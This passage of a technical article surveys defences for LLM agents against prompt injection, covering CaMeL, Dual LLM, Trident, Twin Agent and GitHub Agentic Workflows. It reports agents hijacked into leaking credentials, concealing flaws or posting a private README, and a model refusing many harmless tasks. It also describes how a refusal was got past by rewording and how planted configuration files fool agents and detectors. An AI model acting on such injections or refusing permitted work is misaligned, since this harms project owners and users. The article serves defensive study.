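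One of its findings applies to pipelines with a checking stage. In an early version, an agent could change a file after it was approved but before the executor ran it. Tying each approval to the file's exact bytes raised the share of blocked tampering attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%. The summariser's publishing stage should likewise post exactly the string that the checking stage approved.

### Attacks on live workflows

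Wang and colleagues found exploitable GitHub workflows by analysing their files. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran workflows and attacked them. For each run, they created a temporary repository, submitted the attack as an outsider would, let GitHub execute the workflow and checked the result. They tried 11 attack scenarios on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline.

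Isbarov and colleagues ran 69 attacks on real GitHub workflows and compared the results with predictions from simulated benchmarks. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked and predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. Two other simulators missed all 14. None of the three was designed to reproduce a runner, with its saved tokens and blocked network connections. Low attack success rates on AgentDojo, such as those of Wen and colleagues, therefore can't show that a design is safe on GitHub.

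The 11 scenarios produced 23 combinations of attack and workflow. The table counts an attack as successful if it worked with at least one of the models tested.

| Type of attack | Successful combinations |
| --- | --- |
| Stealing a credential | 5 of 10 |
| Getting a harmful change past the reviewer | 5 of 6 |
| Listing the owner's private repositories | 1 of 3 |
| Running up the owner's model bill | 4 of 4 |
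| All | 15 of 23 |

Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. Isbarov and colleagues ran each combination five times per model, and the five runs in each set all had the same result. Five failed attempts are still statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 43.4%, so they don't show that a workflow is safe.

The most effective attacks used configuration files. Coding agents read a file of standing instructions in the project, called CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md depending on the agent, and treat it as coming from the project's owners. To review a pull request, the workflow downloads the proposed version of the project. If a stranger's pull request adds such a file, the agent loads it as trusted instructions before anyone accepts the change.

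In one scenario, the pull request added a security module that compared secret tokens in an unsafe way, along with a CLAUDE.md saying that a separate team reviewed such comparisons. Claude left the flaw out of its review, but reported it when the file was absent. The attack needed no stolen credential and no command.

Where an attack was placed mattered more than how it was worded. Apart from the attack on the model bill, six of the nine models refused every attack placed in a pull request's description or an issue, but seven of the nine followed both attacks delivered through a configuration file. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model tested, was among the seven that followed them. Two configuration-file attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and the providers may have changed their products since Isbarov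 and colleagues told them about the problems.

A model's resistance to injections in ordinary text doesn't help much if the surrounding software passes it a stranger's file as the owner's instructions. A tool-less transformation avoids this mistake as long as its code never searches the project for instructions. A developer who uses a coding agent as the model stage has to disable instruction files or keep them out of the download.

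Isbarov and colleagues also measured defences against the nine attacks that arrived through pull requests. Removing the agent's command-line tools stopped all four credential thefts, but the four attacks on the reviewer's judgment and the one that ran up the model bill still worked. Preventing the agent from merging changes stopped none of the nine from reaching its original goal, though a misled agent could no longer merge the change itself. These results are what one would expect, since a model without tools can still give a wrong verdict and waste money.

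Two attacks still succeeded when the tool restriction was combined with deleting Markdown files from the download and not saving GitHub's token beside the code. One was a misleading pull request description and the other was the attack on the bill. Accepting pull requests only from trusted authors stopped both, but it meant that no one else could get an automated review.

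## What does separation cost, and what if a task needs both reading and acting?

Separation has little downside for the bug-report summariser, because the model needs only the text it receives. The same is true of most work that turns one text into another. A model can translate a page, categorise a message or extract the dates and amounts from an invoice in one call, without tools.

In other tasks, the next step depends on what the model has just read. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent told to run a project's tests and fix the ones that fail. The outline is easy to plan, but the agent has to read the failure log to know which code to open next. An assistant told to answer an emailed request for information has the same problem, because it can't know what to search for until it has read the email.

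*Trident* (2026), which proposes a design for tasks that need both reading and acting, grades requests by how much they leave to outside content. A request to email Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late specifies the action completely. A request to finish the pending catering tasks in Jane's email specifies the sender and subject but leaves the actions to the email. "Do what Jane's email says" asks the program to follow whatever the email contains, so no policy can reliably separate the user's wishes from an attacker's.

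### What a model loses when it can't look anything up

Suppose a bug report says only "Same crash as #412, but on Linux". An agent with tools would open report 412, but a tool-less summariser can only repeat the sentence or guess what the crash was. It also can't check whether a newer release fixed the problem, or run the program to see if the crash is real.

Ordinary code can do some of the lookups that a tool-less model can't. The fetching stage can search each report for the numbers of other reports and add their text to the prompt. This misses references without a number, such as "the crash Maria found last week". For those, the developer could make two model calls in a fixed order. In the first, the model sees a list of public report titles and returns up to three report numbers. Code checks that the numbers are on the list and fetches those reports, and the second call writes the summary.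 The program makes both calls whatever the first reply contains, so an injection in the first call can only influence which public reports the second call reads.

The prompts get longer, though, and contain more text from strangers. The developer also has to decide in advance how many lookups to allow, and a difficult bug may need nine when the program allows three.

### Planning before reading

In several designs, the model that chooses actions on the user's behalf does not read strangers' text. In the Dual LLM pattern, ordinary software called the controller sits between the privileged model and the quarantined one. Willison's example is a request to summarise the user's latest email.

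1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model requests the latest email under the name VAR1. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the quarantined model's reply as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
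5. The privileged model requests that the user see a short heading followed by VAR2. The controller fills in the summary and displays it.

If an email contains an instruction to delete the user's messages, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only when that output is a choice from a fixed set of categories and code has checked it.

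Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants less pleasant to use and, what worried him more, much harder to build. If a developer later adds a feature that accidentally shows the email's text to the privileged model, the separation no longer protects the user.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a simpler design, plan-then-execute, in which the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. For "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the plan is to read today's calendar, then email John Doe's address. An injection in a stranger's calendar invitation may change the email's contents, but it can't add a third action or change the recipient.

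A fixed plan can still allow harm. If a file assistant's plan contains only a search command and a move command, an injection might make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Fixing the plan also removes useful feedback. A database agent that commits to its queries in advance can't add another after seeing the results.

Other patterns in the same paper restrict the task further. An action selector picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results, like a customer service program that can only link to the last order or the password page. The map-reduce pattern uses a separate call for each document, as in the paper's fix for the program that summarises product reviews. Context minimisation removes the user's words before the model writes its final reply, so a customer who types an injection asking for a large discount can't influence the offer.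 The sixth pattern, code-then-execute, has the model write its plan as a program.

### How CaMeL protects the recipient's address

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known version of code-then-execute, and identified a flaw in the Dual LLM pattern. Willison (2025) accepts the criticism and goes through the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

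Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model makes a sensible plan to find the notes, extract the address and document name, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extraction, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model can't detect the change because it never receives the address, so the assistant follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

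CaMeL guards against this by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records which values each new value depends on. An address extracted from the notes therefore carries a record of its origin. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, such as sending email only to trusted recipients. If the address isn't trusted under the policy, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

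The design has a privacy benefit too. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be a small one that runs on the user's own computer. The company that provides the larger model then never sees the user's documents.

Willison described CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. Those guarantees depend on policies that somebody has to write and maintain. He doubted that ordinary users could do this well, since he struggles with such rules himself. A strict policy will also block legitimate actions. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* notes that a rule accepting recipients only from the user's original request would stop an assistant from adding one for a good reason that emerged later.

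### How many tasks does CaMeL still complete?

*Trident* tests CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a version that divides the tools among several agents, each protected by CaMeL. The completion rates below come from runs without an attack.

| Test | Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Security policies |
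| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo (*Trident*) | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | On |
| AgentDojo (*Trident*) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% | On |
| Several agents (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | None |
| Several agents (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | None |
| Several agents (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | None |

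The older models completed about half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, while GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 lost much less. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that more capable models cope better with planning in advance, which makes sense because they are better at writing a program that anticipates what might happen.

The figures for the newer models probably understate how much CaMeL reduces performance. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like a security test. The table leaves those out, so Fable 5's loss of 6.7 points is three tasks out of 45. On a second benchmark, covering industrial maintenance, Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0% and GPT-5.5 from 87.5% to 82.1%.

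Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without security policies, to avoid choosing among the many possible ones. That removes the check on the recipient's address, which was CaMeL's main improvement on the Dual LLM pattern. Adding policies can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with each of the two models tested when its policies were enforced. Randori, the agent proposed in that paper, always enforces its restrictions and completed roughly twice as many.

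Protecting each agent separately also left a gap, because one agent could copy website text into its instructions to another, which then trusted the text as a request from its user. Closing this gap lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate further, to 66.0%, but left Fable 5's at 84.4%.

Fixed plans explain only part of the loss. According to *Trident*, 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks have a plan that depends on what the agent reads. Failing all 20 would lower the completion rate by at most 21 points, but GPT-4.1's rate fell by 40. Some of the other failures probably come from policies that block harmless actions, and some from the difficulty of handling data without seeing it. A program's author has to write the code that parses a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

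CaMeL did very badly on tasks where the plan depends on the content being read. *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on the text that carries the injection. Without an attack, GPT-4.1 completed about 86% of the benchmark's tasks undefended and 7.4% with CaMeL. Over all 1,215 runs with CaMeL, most of which included an attack, it finished the task in 116. In 574 runs, the policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker but depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. No attack succeeded, but that would also be true of an assistant that took no actions.

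Small surprises can also defeat a fixed plan. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* describes a web service that responds to a request at its old address by giving the new one. An ordinary agent would try the new address, but a program written in advance stops unless its author foresaw the problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a less obvious failure. An agent couldn't find data for the requested period, so it returned data for a nearby one, and the program that had called it continued as normal.

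### Letting short hints through

Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent for tasks that need constant replanning. The Explore Agent reads the bug report, and the Safe Agent edits the code. Before each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint, normally limited to 100 characters.

A hint can be that short because the Explore Agent also sees everything the Safe Agent has done so far. The hint only has to supply what the Safe Agent is missing for its next step, not summarise the whole report. If the Safe Agent is already looking at the right file, for example, the hint might just name the input that triggers the crash. Hu and colleagues compare this to video compression, which stores the differences between frames instead of every frame in full.

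| Tasks | Model | Completed, undefended | Completed, Twin Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Twin Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Customer records and finance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

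The small gains in completion are probably chance, since 1.3 points on the bug-fixing test is three tasks out of 232. More important, completion hardly fell. Without hints, the same design fixed none of the bugs. CaMeL completed 30.9% of the AgentDojo tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Hu and colleagues allowed it three attempts at writing a program instead of the usual ten. Its developers had reported about 35%.

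The average includes one large drop, on AgentDojo's tasks in the messaging program Slack, where completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, or from 19 tasks to 14.

Twin Agent keeps most of its usefulness because it lets free text through, which Jacob and colleagues' typed hand-off doesn't allow. Its security therefore depends on the assumption that an injection must be long to fool a strong model, and Hu and colleagues give no formal guarantee. They found that longer hints helped the Safe Agent complete more tasks but also let more attacks succeed.

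Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggested that a coding agent could safely read descriptions of strangers' code if each function name had at most 30 characters. Willison doubted that a length limit is enough. He gave the example "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance", which has 29 characters and suggests a command that deletes files.

The bug-fixing test also treated only the report as hostile. The Safe Agent read the project's files and the output of its commands directly, so an injection in the code would have bypassed the hints.

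### Limiting how much the content can decide

*Trident* is stricter. Its planning model never reads untrusted text but can query a quarantined model, which answers from a limited set of options. Ordinary code counts how many bits each answer could carry and limits the total. Anything longer, such as a drafted reply, stays in a sealed variable.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to deal with a caterer's email that contains an invoice and some requests. The planning model receives the supplier's name and the fact that there is an invoice. A policy set before anyone read the email lets the assistant pay only one invoice, of up to $5,000, and only to an account in the company's supplier records. If an injection gives new bank details, the policy blocks the payment. The attacker could still raise the amount up to the limit, because the amount comes from the email.

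With GPT-4.1, this design completed 54.2% of the attacked ReplanInject runs, compared with 9.8% for CaMeL and 20.2% for the undefended agent, which the attacks often diverted from its task. On the 18 hardest tasks, where the content decides which actions to take, completion ranged from 22.0% to 41.4%, depending on the model.

*Trident* proves that an attacker with a total budget of *b* bits can select among at most 2ᵇ courses of action. This limit is loose, since a budget of 24 bits, at the low end of what a typical run used, allows nearly 17 million. The budgets in the main tests were also too high to stop anything, so the results of those tests came from the sealed variables, the policies and the approvals.

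### What the extra machinery costs to run

A tool-less pipeline may cost less in model fees than an agent because it makes a fixed number of calls. Designs that let a model act cost more. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, an average run cost 1.2 cents undefended, 3.4 cents with CaMeL and 11.9 cents with Trident. Twin Agent roughly doubled the cost of fixing a bug. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-based design had an overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens. The same method built on Fides, a related defence, had an overhead of 29.6 times because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

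These amounts are small next to an hour of an employee's time, but delays may matter more. With Trident, a ReplanInject run averaged 34 seconds on GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds on Sonnet 4.5. Each pipeline stage adds the time needed to start another machine and move data to it. Users would notice an extra two minutes in a chat window, but not in a nightly summary.

Separation may add few secrets. The summariser needs a model key and a posting token whether it runs as one job or four, and GitHub creates and cancels job tokens automatically. The work grows when an organisation replaces one broad key with several narrow ones and has to store and renew each one. A company with 30 pipelines and three long-lived keys in each has 90 keys to replace on schedule. Temporary tokens avoid most of this work where the outside service supports them.

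**Rigid formats** cause smaller but more frequent trouble. If the developer adds a new label to the model stage but not to the checking stage, every correct use of that label fails. CaMeL's policies need similar upkeep, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists "policy sprawl" and latency among CaMeL's practical limits. Trident's rules may need less work than they seem to. Replacing its handwritten top-level policies with generic ones lowered GPT-4.1's completion rate under attack only from 54.2% to 52.5%, though users would have had to approve slightly more actions.

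**Debugging** also gets harder. When a summary fails to appear, the fault could be in any of four jobs, each with its own log, and running the model again may produce a different summary that passes. The developer has to save every hand-off to reproduce the failure, and the saved files contain strangers' text that nobody should paste into an ordinary coding agent. But a saved hand-off also lets the developer test the publishing stage alone without calling the model, which is much harder with an agent whose every step depends on the previous one.

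### Approvals that turn into habit

Many of these designs rely on a person to decide when the rules don't give an answer. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would suffer "dialog fatigue" and click "OK" as fast as possible. CaMeL's developers acknowledge the same risk. To show that tiredness affects even careful people, Willison cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message in March 2025 while jet-lagged.

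Most approval requests are for harmless actions. In *Trident*'s tests with GPT-4.1, the assistant asked for approval 0.91 times per attacked run, and 8.8% of those requests showed the attacker's action. The rest were for parts of the user's own task. In ordinary use, most runs contain no attack. If one run in 1,000 did, and harmless runs produced as many requests, about one request in 11,000 would show an attacker's action. Someone who gave the assistant ten tasks a day would approve harmless requests for more than three years, on average, before seeing a harmful one.

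That test calculated results for two hypothetical users, one who grants every request and one who rejects every request that shows the attacker's action. With GPT-4.1, 4.1% of attacks succeeded in the first case and none in the second. Real users will fall somewhere between the two, and after three years of harmless requests they are probably closer to the first.

Even an attentive user can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injected email can carry stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen. Instead of asking to install a malicious package, an injected coding agent might add a line that refers to it and let the developer install it later. They also note that checking an email through a voice assistant is much harder than reading it on a desktop computer.

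Asking the user for approval less often is therefore better than adding more warnings. Trident doesn't ask about actions whose inputs are all trusted, which removes some of the pointless requests. Willison also considered approving low-risk actions automatically, based on a model of which ones are usually safe, but was nervous about this because attackers look for the cases where such estimates are wrong.

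### Is a narrow agent useful enough?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for specific applications, with limits chosen for each. Willison called this "not a popular trade-off" but a realistic one. The researchers think an email assistant would lose little from planning in advance, because strangers' emails should rarely determine which actions it takes.

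Hu and colleagues object that rigid designs lose too much to be practical for every task, and *Architecting Secure AI Agents* argues that agents in changing environments often have to replan. A stronger form of the objection is that if a secure assistant fails at half of what people ask, they may switch to an ordinary agent and give it all their passwords, leaving them less safe than they would be with a moderately secure assistant. This is plausible, since turning CaMeL off would have almost doubled the number of AgentDojo tasks GPT-4.1 completed. But neither Hu and colleagues nor *Trident* measured how often people switch.

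Better models make it more tempting to skip separation. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, undefended GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so CaMeL prevented none and lowered the model's completion rate by 13 points. They warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak. Results for Sonnet 4.5 support that concern. It resisted every attack on AgentDojo without a defence, but 12.9% of attacks succeeded against it on ReplanInject, where the injection is part of the text the task depends on.

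Whether the loss is worth it depends on what an attack could cost. If a completed task saves the user $5, a drop of 13.4 points costs 67 cents per task. If one task in 10,000 would otherwise end in a successful injection, the average injection must do more than $6,700 of damage for the defence to pay for itself. Damage that large seems unlikely for an assistant that books restaurants but quite possible for one that can publish software or pay invoices.

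An agent can often do its work without being able to publish the result. A debugging agent, for example, needs to open files and run tests, but it can do both on a copy of the project, in a job that can't change the original. OpenAI's replacement for its archived recipe works this way and passes only a patch to the job with write access. The agent can replan as often as it likes, and a person reviews one finished change instead of each command. An injection can still misuse the tools inside the model stage, so this design gives up the tool-less model, but it keeps the separate credentials that protect the project's users. The same approach works for emails if the assistant saves drafts and the user sends them. It doesn't work when the task requires an immediate outside action, such as a payment or a booking.

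The designs below suit different tasks, and a developer should generally choose the earliest row that fits.

| Kind of task | Example | Suitable design | Main cost or remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt can contain everything the model needs | Summarising, translating, classifying or extracting | Tool-less model stage and a publishing stage without a model | False or incomplete output |
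| The model needs a few related documents | Linking a bug report to earlier ones | Code that fetches them, with a fixed number of model calls | More strangers' text in the prompt; a limit on lookups |
| The request names every action and recipient | Sending today's schedule to a named person | Plan-then-execute or Dual LLM | An injection can change the message |
| A few limited answers decide what to do | Choosing a meeting time | Typed hand-off | Permitted answers that are wrong |
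| An action's details come from untrusted text | Sending Bob the document he asked for | CaMeL with policies | Fewer completed tasks; policies to maintain; approvals |
| Each step depends on the last, but the result can wait for review | Debugging | Agent working on a copy without publishing rights, or Twin Agent | Misuse of tools in the copy; a harmful change that the reviewer misses |
| The content decides on actions that can't wait | Paying an invoice and answering the supplier's requests | Trident, with strict limits on amounts and recipients | Many unfinished tasks; reliance on approvals |
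| The request leaves everything to a stranger's text | "Do what this email says" | A person who reads the email and decides | The user's time |

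## How does GitHub's agent system apply the principle, and where did it leak?

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a ready-made system for running agents that can investigate a problem and propose changes but can't publish anything directly. A developer describes a task in English in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns the file into a GitHub Actions workflow with several jobs. The agent can be Copilot, Claude or Codex. The system follows only part of the principle because the agent keeps its tools, but the agent's process holds no secrets and its job can't write to the repository. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that a technical preview came out in February 2026 and the general release on 28 October.

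GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in a GitHub Actions job shares one machine, so the designers assumed the agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't. They also assumed it would misuse its legitimate channels, as later happened in the GitLost attack.

### From a stranger's issue to a posted comment

A public project might use a workflow that replies to every new bug report with a comment about related bugs. GitHub's *Security Architecture* described the order in which the jobs run in May 2026.

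1. The first job checks whether the person who triggered the run has a suitable role in the project. A workflow that serves strangers has to let them through.
2. The next job cleans the report's text. It strips control characters, disables HTML tags, replaces web addresses outside a trusted list with "(redacted)" and cuts off anything beyond half a megabyte.
3. The agent job downloads the project, builds the prompt and starts the agent. Its GitHub token can only read. To post a comment, the agent has to send a request to a special tool, which saves the request for later.
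4. A detection job asks a model whether the saved requests look malicious.
5. If the model finds no threat, a job with permission to write to issues posts the comment.

The cleaning disables markup that a browser might act on, but it keeps the words inside. A polite request in plain English passes through unchanged, and an HTML comment in the issue, which people don't see on the page, still reaches the agent as ordinary text.

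The agent runs in an isolated container inside the job's virtual machine, and trusted software in other containers controls the agent's contact with the outside. A firewall lets the agent reach only listed websites. A proxy holds the model key, as in OpenAI's Codex action. A gateway holds the tokens for other tools, including the one that reads code and issues from GitHub. The gateway starts each tool as a separate program called an MCP server, after the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software.

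| Credential | Where it is | What a hijacked agent can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model key | Proxy, on the agent's machine | Send requests to the model without seeing the key |
| Tokens for reading GitHub and using other tools | Gateway and its tool servers, on the agent's machine | Make any request that the tools permit |
| GitHub token that can write | A later job | Request an operation that the workflow's author has permitted |

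The write token has the strongest protection because the job that uses it starts only after the agent has finished. The other credentials depend on the boundary between containers on one machine. GitHub acknowledges that a flaw in the gateway, the container software or the operating system kernel could break that boundary. According to Rojas, the October release can also run agents in their own small virtual machines, which should make escape harder.

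GitHub also warns against relying on the proxy to control code already running in the agent's container. A hijacked agent can therefore spend the project's money, as in the OpenAI design. Rojas reports a default cap of $10 per run, but 50 planted issues could cost up to $500 if each one starts a run.

### What a coding agent needs from the machine

In *Under the hood*, GitHub writes that agents without secrets "require a fundamental trade-off between security and utility". A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and the project's files to build software and run tests. Putting a complete copy of these in the agent's container would have duplicated setup work that GitHub Actions already does. It would also have required opening the firewall to more websites so the container could download the software.

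GitHub instead lets the agent read the runner's own files but not change them, and hides selected folders by covering them with empty ones. The agent can then use the compiler already on the machine. But somebody has to know which folders to cover, and a credential in an unexpected place could remain readable. *Security Architecture* describes a somewhat different arrangement, in which the agent sees only some of the system's folders but can write to the home and temporary folders. A tool-less summariser avoids this trade-off because its model never runs a program.

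### Safe outputs

GitHub's "safe outputs" system saves, checks and carries out the agent's write requests. The workflow's author lists the permitted operations, such as adding a label, posting a comment or opening a pull request, and can limit how many are allowed, for example three pull requests per run. Code removes unwanted content such as web addresses. Each write job gets only the permissions for its own operation, so the job that posts comments can't change the project's code.

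Most of the checks in a run are fixed code, with one important exception.

| Check | Made by | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role of whoever triggered the run | Code | A stranger's text, if a trusted person or program triggers the run |
| Cleaning of incoming text | Code | Instructions in ordinary English |
| List of permitted websites | Code | Data sent through a permitted site |
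| Permitted operations and their number | Code | A harmful use of a permitted operation |
| Search for secrets | Code | Encoded secrets, and confidential text that isn't a credential |
| Threat detection | A model, with optional scanners | Anything that fools the model and the scanners |
| Cleaning of outgoing text | Code | False or confidential statements |

The detection model runs in a separate job that has no write permission and returns only a verdict. This keeps the posting token out of the model's job. The model checks the saved requests, any code changes and the original prompt for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the task. But the original prompt can include the attacker's text, so an injection can target the detector as well as the agent. By default both use the same AI engine, so the same text is more likely to fool both. Workflow authors can add conventional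 scanners that search for credentials or dangerous code.

*Security Architecture* says that the system writes nothing until the detector returns a "safe" verdict, but some configurations allow writes without one. The discussion of a July 2026 code change, GitHub's *feat* (2026), includes a message from a workflow that opened a pull request even though its detector had "failed to produce results". The workflow ran in "warn mode", which added a notice that a person had to review the output.

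Workflow authors can also bypass the system's protections. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. The default strict mode rejects write permissions for the agent's workflow, so an author has to turn strict mode off to grant them. A custom job needs the same care as any other publishing stage, especially if it reads the agent's output.

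### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published an attack called GitLost. It targeted a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. Levi explains in *GitLost* that the workflow's agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting. It included a request for the contents of README files. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched one README from the public repository and another from a private one, then posted both in a public comment.

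Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Copilot refused the instruction when it stood alone, but followed it after the researchers reworded it as a continuation of the existing task. They found the wording by trying variations, as an attacker would. The refusal was a probabilistic defence, and rewording is a common way to get past one.

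Noma ran the demonstration on its own repositories, so no real organisation lost data. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, wrote in September that there were no confirmed reports of real attackers using the method.

### Why the separate write job didn't help

The permission system didn't have to fail for the leak to happen. The workflow's author had permitted comments, the agent requested one, and a separate job could post it with the correct token. The secret search could miss the leak because the README didn't have to contain a credential, and the agent didn't need to visit an outside website. A detection model might have flagged a problem, but it examines saved files, not the live repositories, and a README pasted into a comment looks much like ordinary documentation.

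Separating the write job still kept the attacker from using the agent to do things like publish a release or change the code, but it didn't limit what the agent could read. The gateway kept the reading token away from the agent but used it at the agent's request, which made the gateway another confused deputy. The agent also had all three of the properties that should not be combined under Meta's Rule of Two.

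The missing condition is simple to write down. Let *R* be everything the agent can read during a run, and let *A* be everyone who can see its output. For each item *r* in *R*, let readers(*r*) be the people who already have permission to read it. The output can't disclose anything new to its audience if

*A* ⊆ readers(*r*) for every *r* in *R*.

In Noma's demonstration, the reply's audience *A* was everyone on the internet, but only people with access to the private repository were allowed to read its README. The condition therefore failed before anyone wrote the malicious issue. A developer can meet the condition by removing the private repository from *R*, the set of what the agent can read, or by posting the reply where only people with access to that repository can see it.

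Read permissions and the audience for the output have to be limited together, because neither is dangerous alone. An agent that reads every repository in a company can safely report to the two administrators who already have the same access. If somebody later lets it comment on public issues, it becomes dangerous even though its read access hasn't changed. A public helpdesk agent can also become dangerous if somebody gives it a broader token to find more related bugs. A colleague who reviews only the latest change may see nothing unusual.

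The condition also covers leaks between private repositories. If an agent can read a payroll repository with five authorised readers and post in an engineering repository with 200, an injection can expose salaries without making anything public.

A narrower output would have made the attack much slower. An uncompressed README of 4,000 characters fits in one comment, but an agent that could only choose one of eight labels would need more than 10,000 runs to leak it. GitHub does not intend its architecture to stop covert channels, which are hidden ways to signal information.

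### Who can influence the agent

GitHub had a defence against strangers' text, called integrity filtering, before Noma published the attack. The gateway checks who wrote each issue, comment or pull request and removes content below a chosen level of trust before the agent sees it. In May 2026, GitHub's documentation listed four levels that a workflow could require.

| Minimum level | What the agent can see |
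| --- | --- |
| Merged | Changes that the project has accepted, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | The above, plus text from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | The above, plus text from outside contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Everything except text from blocked users |

Workflows in public repositories used "approved" by default, and those in private repositories had no filter. A maintainer could read a stranger's issue and add a label that raised it to "approved". A related setting, lockdown mode, hides public issues and comments by people who can't change the code. GitHub says this mode switches on automatically when a public repository uses a custom token.

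These defaults should have made GitLost harder, but they didn't stop it, for several possible reasons. The filter works on the results of tool calls, so it would miss the text of the triggering issue if the cleaning job puts that text straight into the prompt. The researchers also used their own repositories, so the account that opened the issue may have counted as trusted. Or the workflow may have had a lower setting.

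Filtering by author can't solve the problem for a workflow whose purpose is to read strangers' reports. The bug-report summariser would need the level "none", which GitHub recommends for tasks such as spam detection, provided somebody reviews the output before it is applied. The highest level isn't completely safe either, because if a maintainer accepts a stranger's documentation change without noticing an instruction hidden in it, the filter will give that text the highest level of trust.

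### Where private data can go

By default, an agent can read its own repository and public ones. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that reading other private repositories requires a personal access token or an app's credentials. GitLost therefore depended on somebody granting extra access, and Expert Insights reasonably calls the workflow misconfigured. The mistake is easy to make, though, because an agent that looks for related bugs across a company's projects needs such access, and the setting that restricts which repositories it can read defaulted to "all", meaning every repository the token could reach.

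*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes narrower choices, including a single repository or public repositories only. Giving the workflow a narrower token is still safer. The filter can reduce what a token allows but can't extend it, so a mistake in the filter settings exposes less when the token is narrow.

Noma told GitHub about GitLost before publishing it. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub hadn't responded to questions from The Register, a technology news site. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub hadn't added it. The article also reported that Noma thought no code change could fix the flaw.

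Code can't reliably stop a model from following a stranger's request, but it can prevent an agent with a public output from reading private repositories. GitHub already had rules for this in the gateway's specification by 12 July, six days after Noma's post, when it merged the code change called *feat*.

The change added a setting to turn off two default protections. One apparently restricts the agent to public repositories when its workflow runs in a public repository. The other takes into account whether a tool writes to a public place. An author can turn off both protections or exempt particular tool servers from the second. Strict mode allows only the exemption for particular servers. GitHub documented these rules in the same change.

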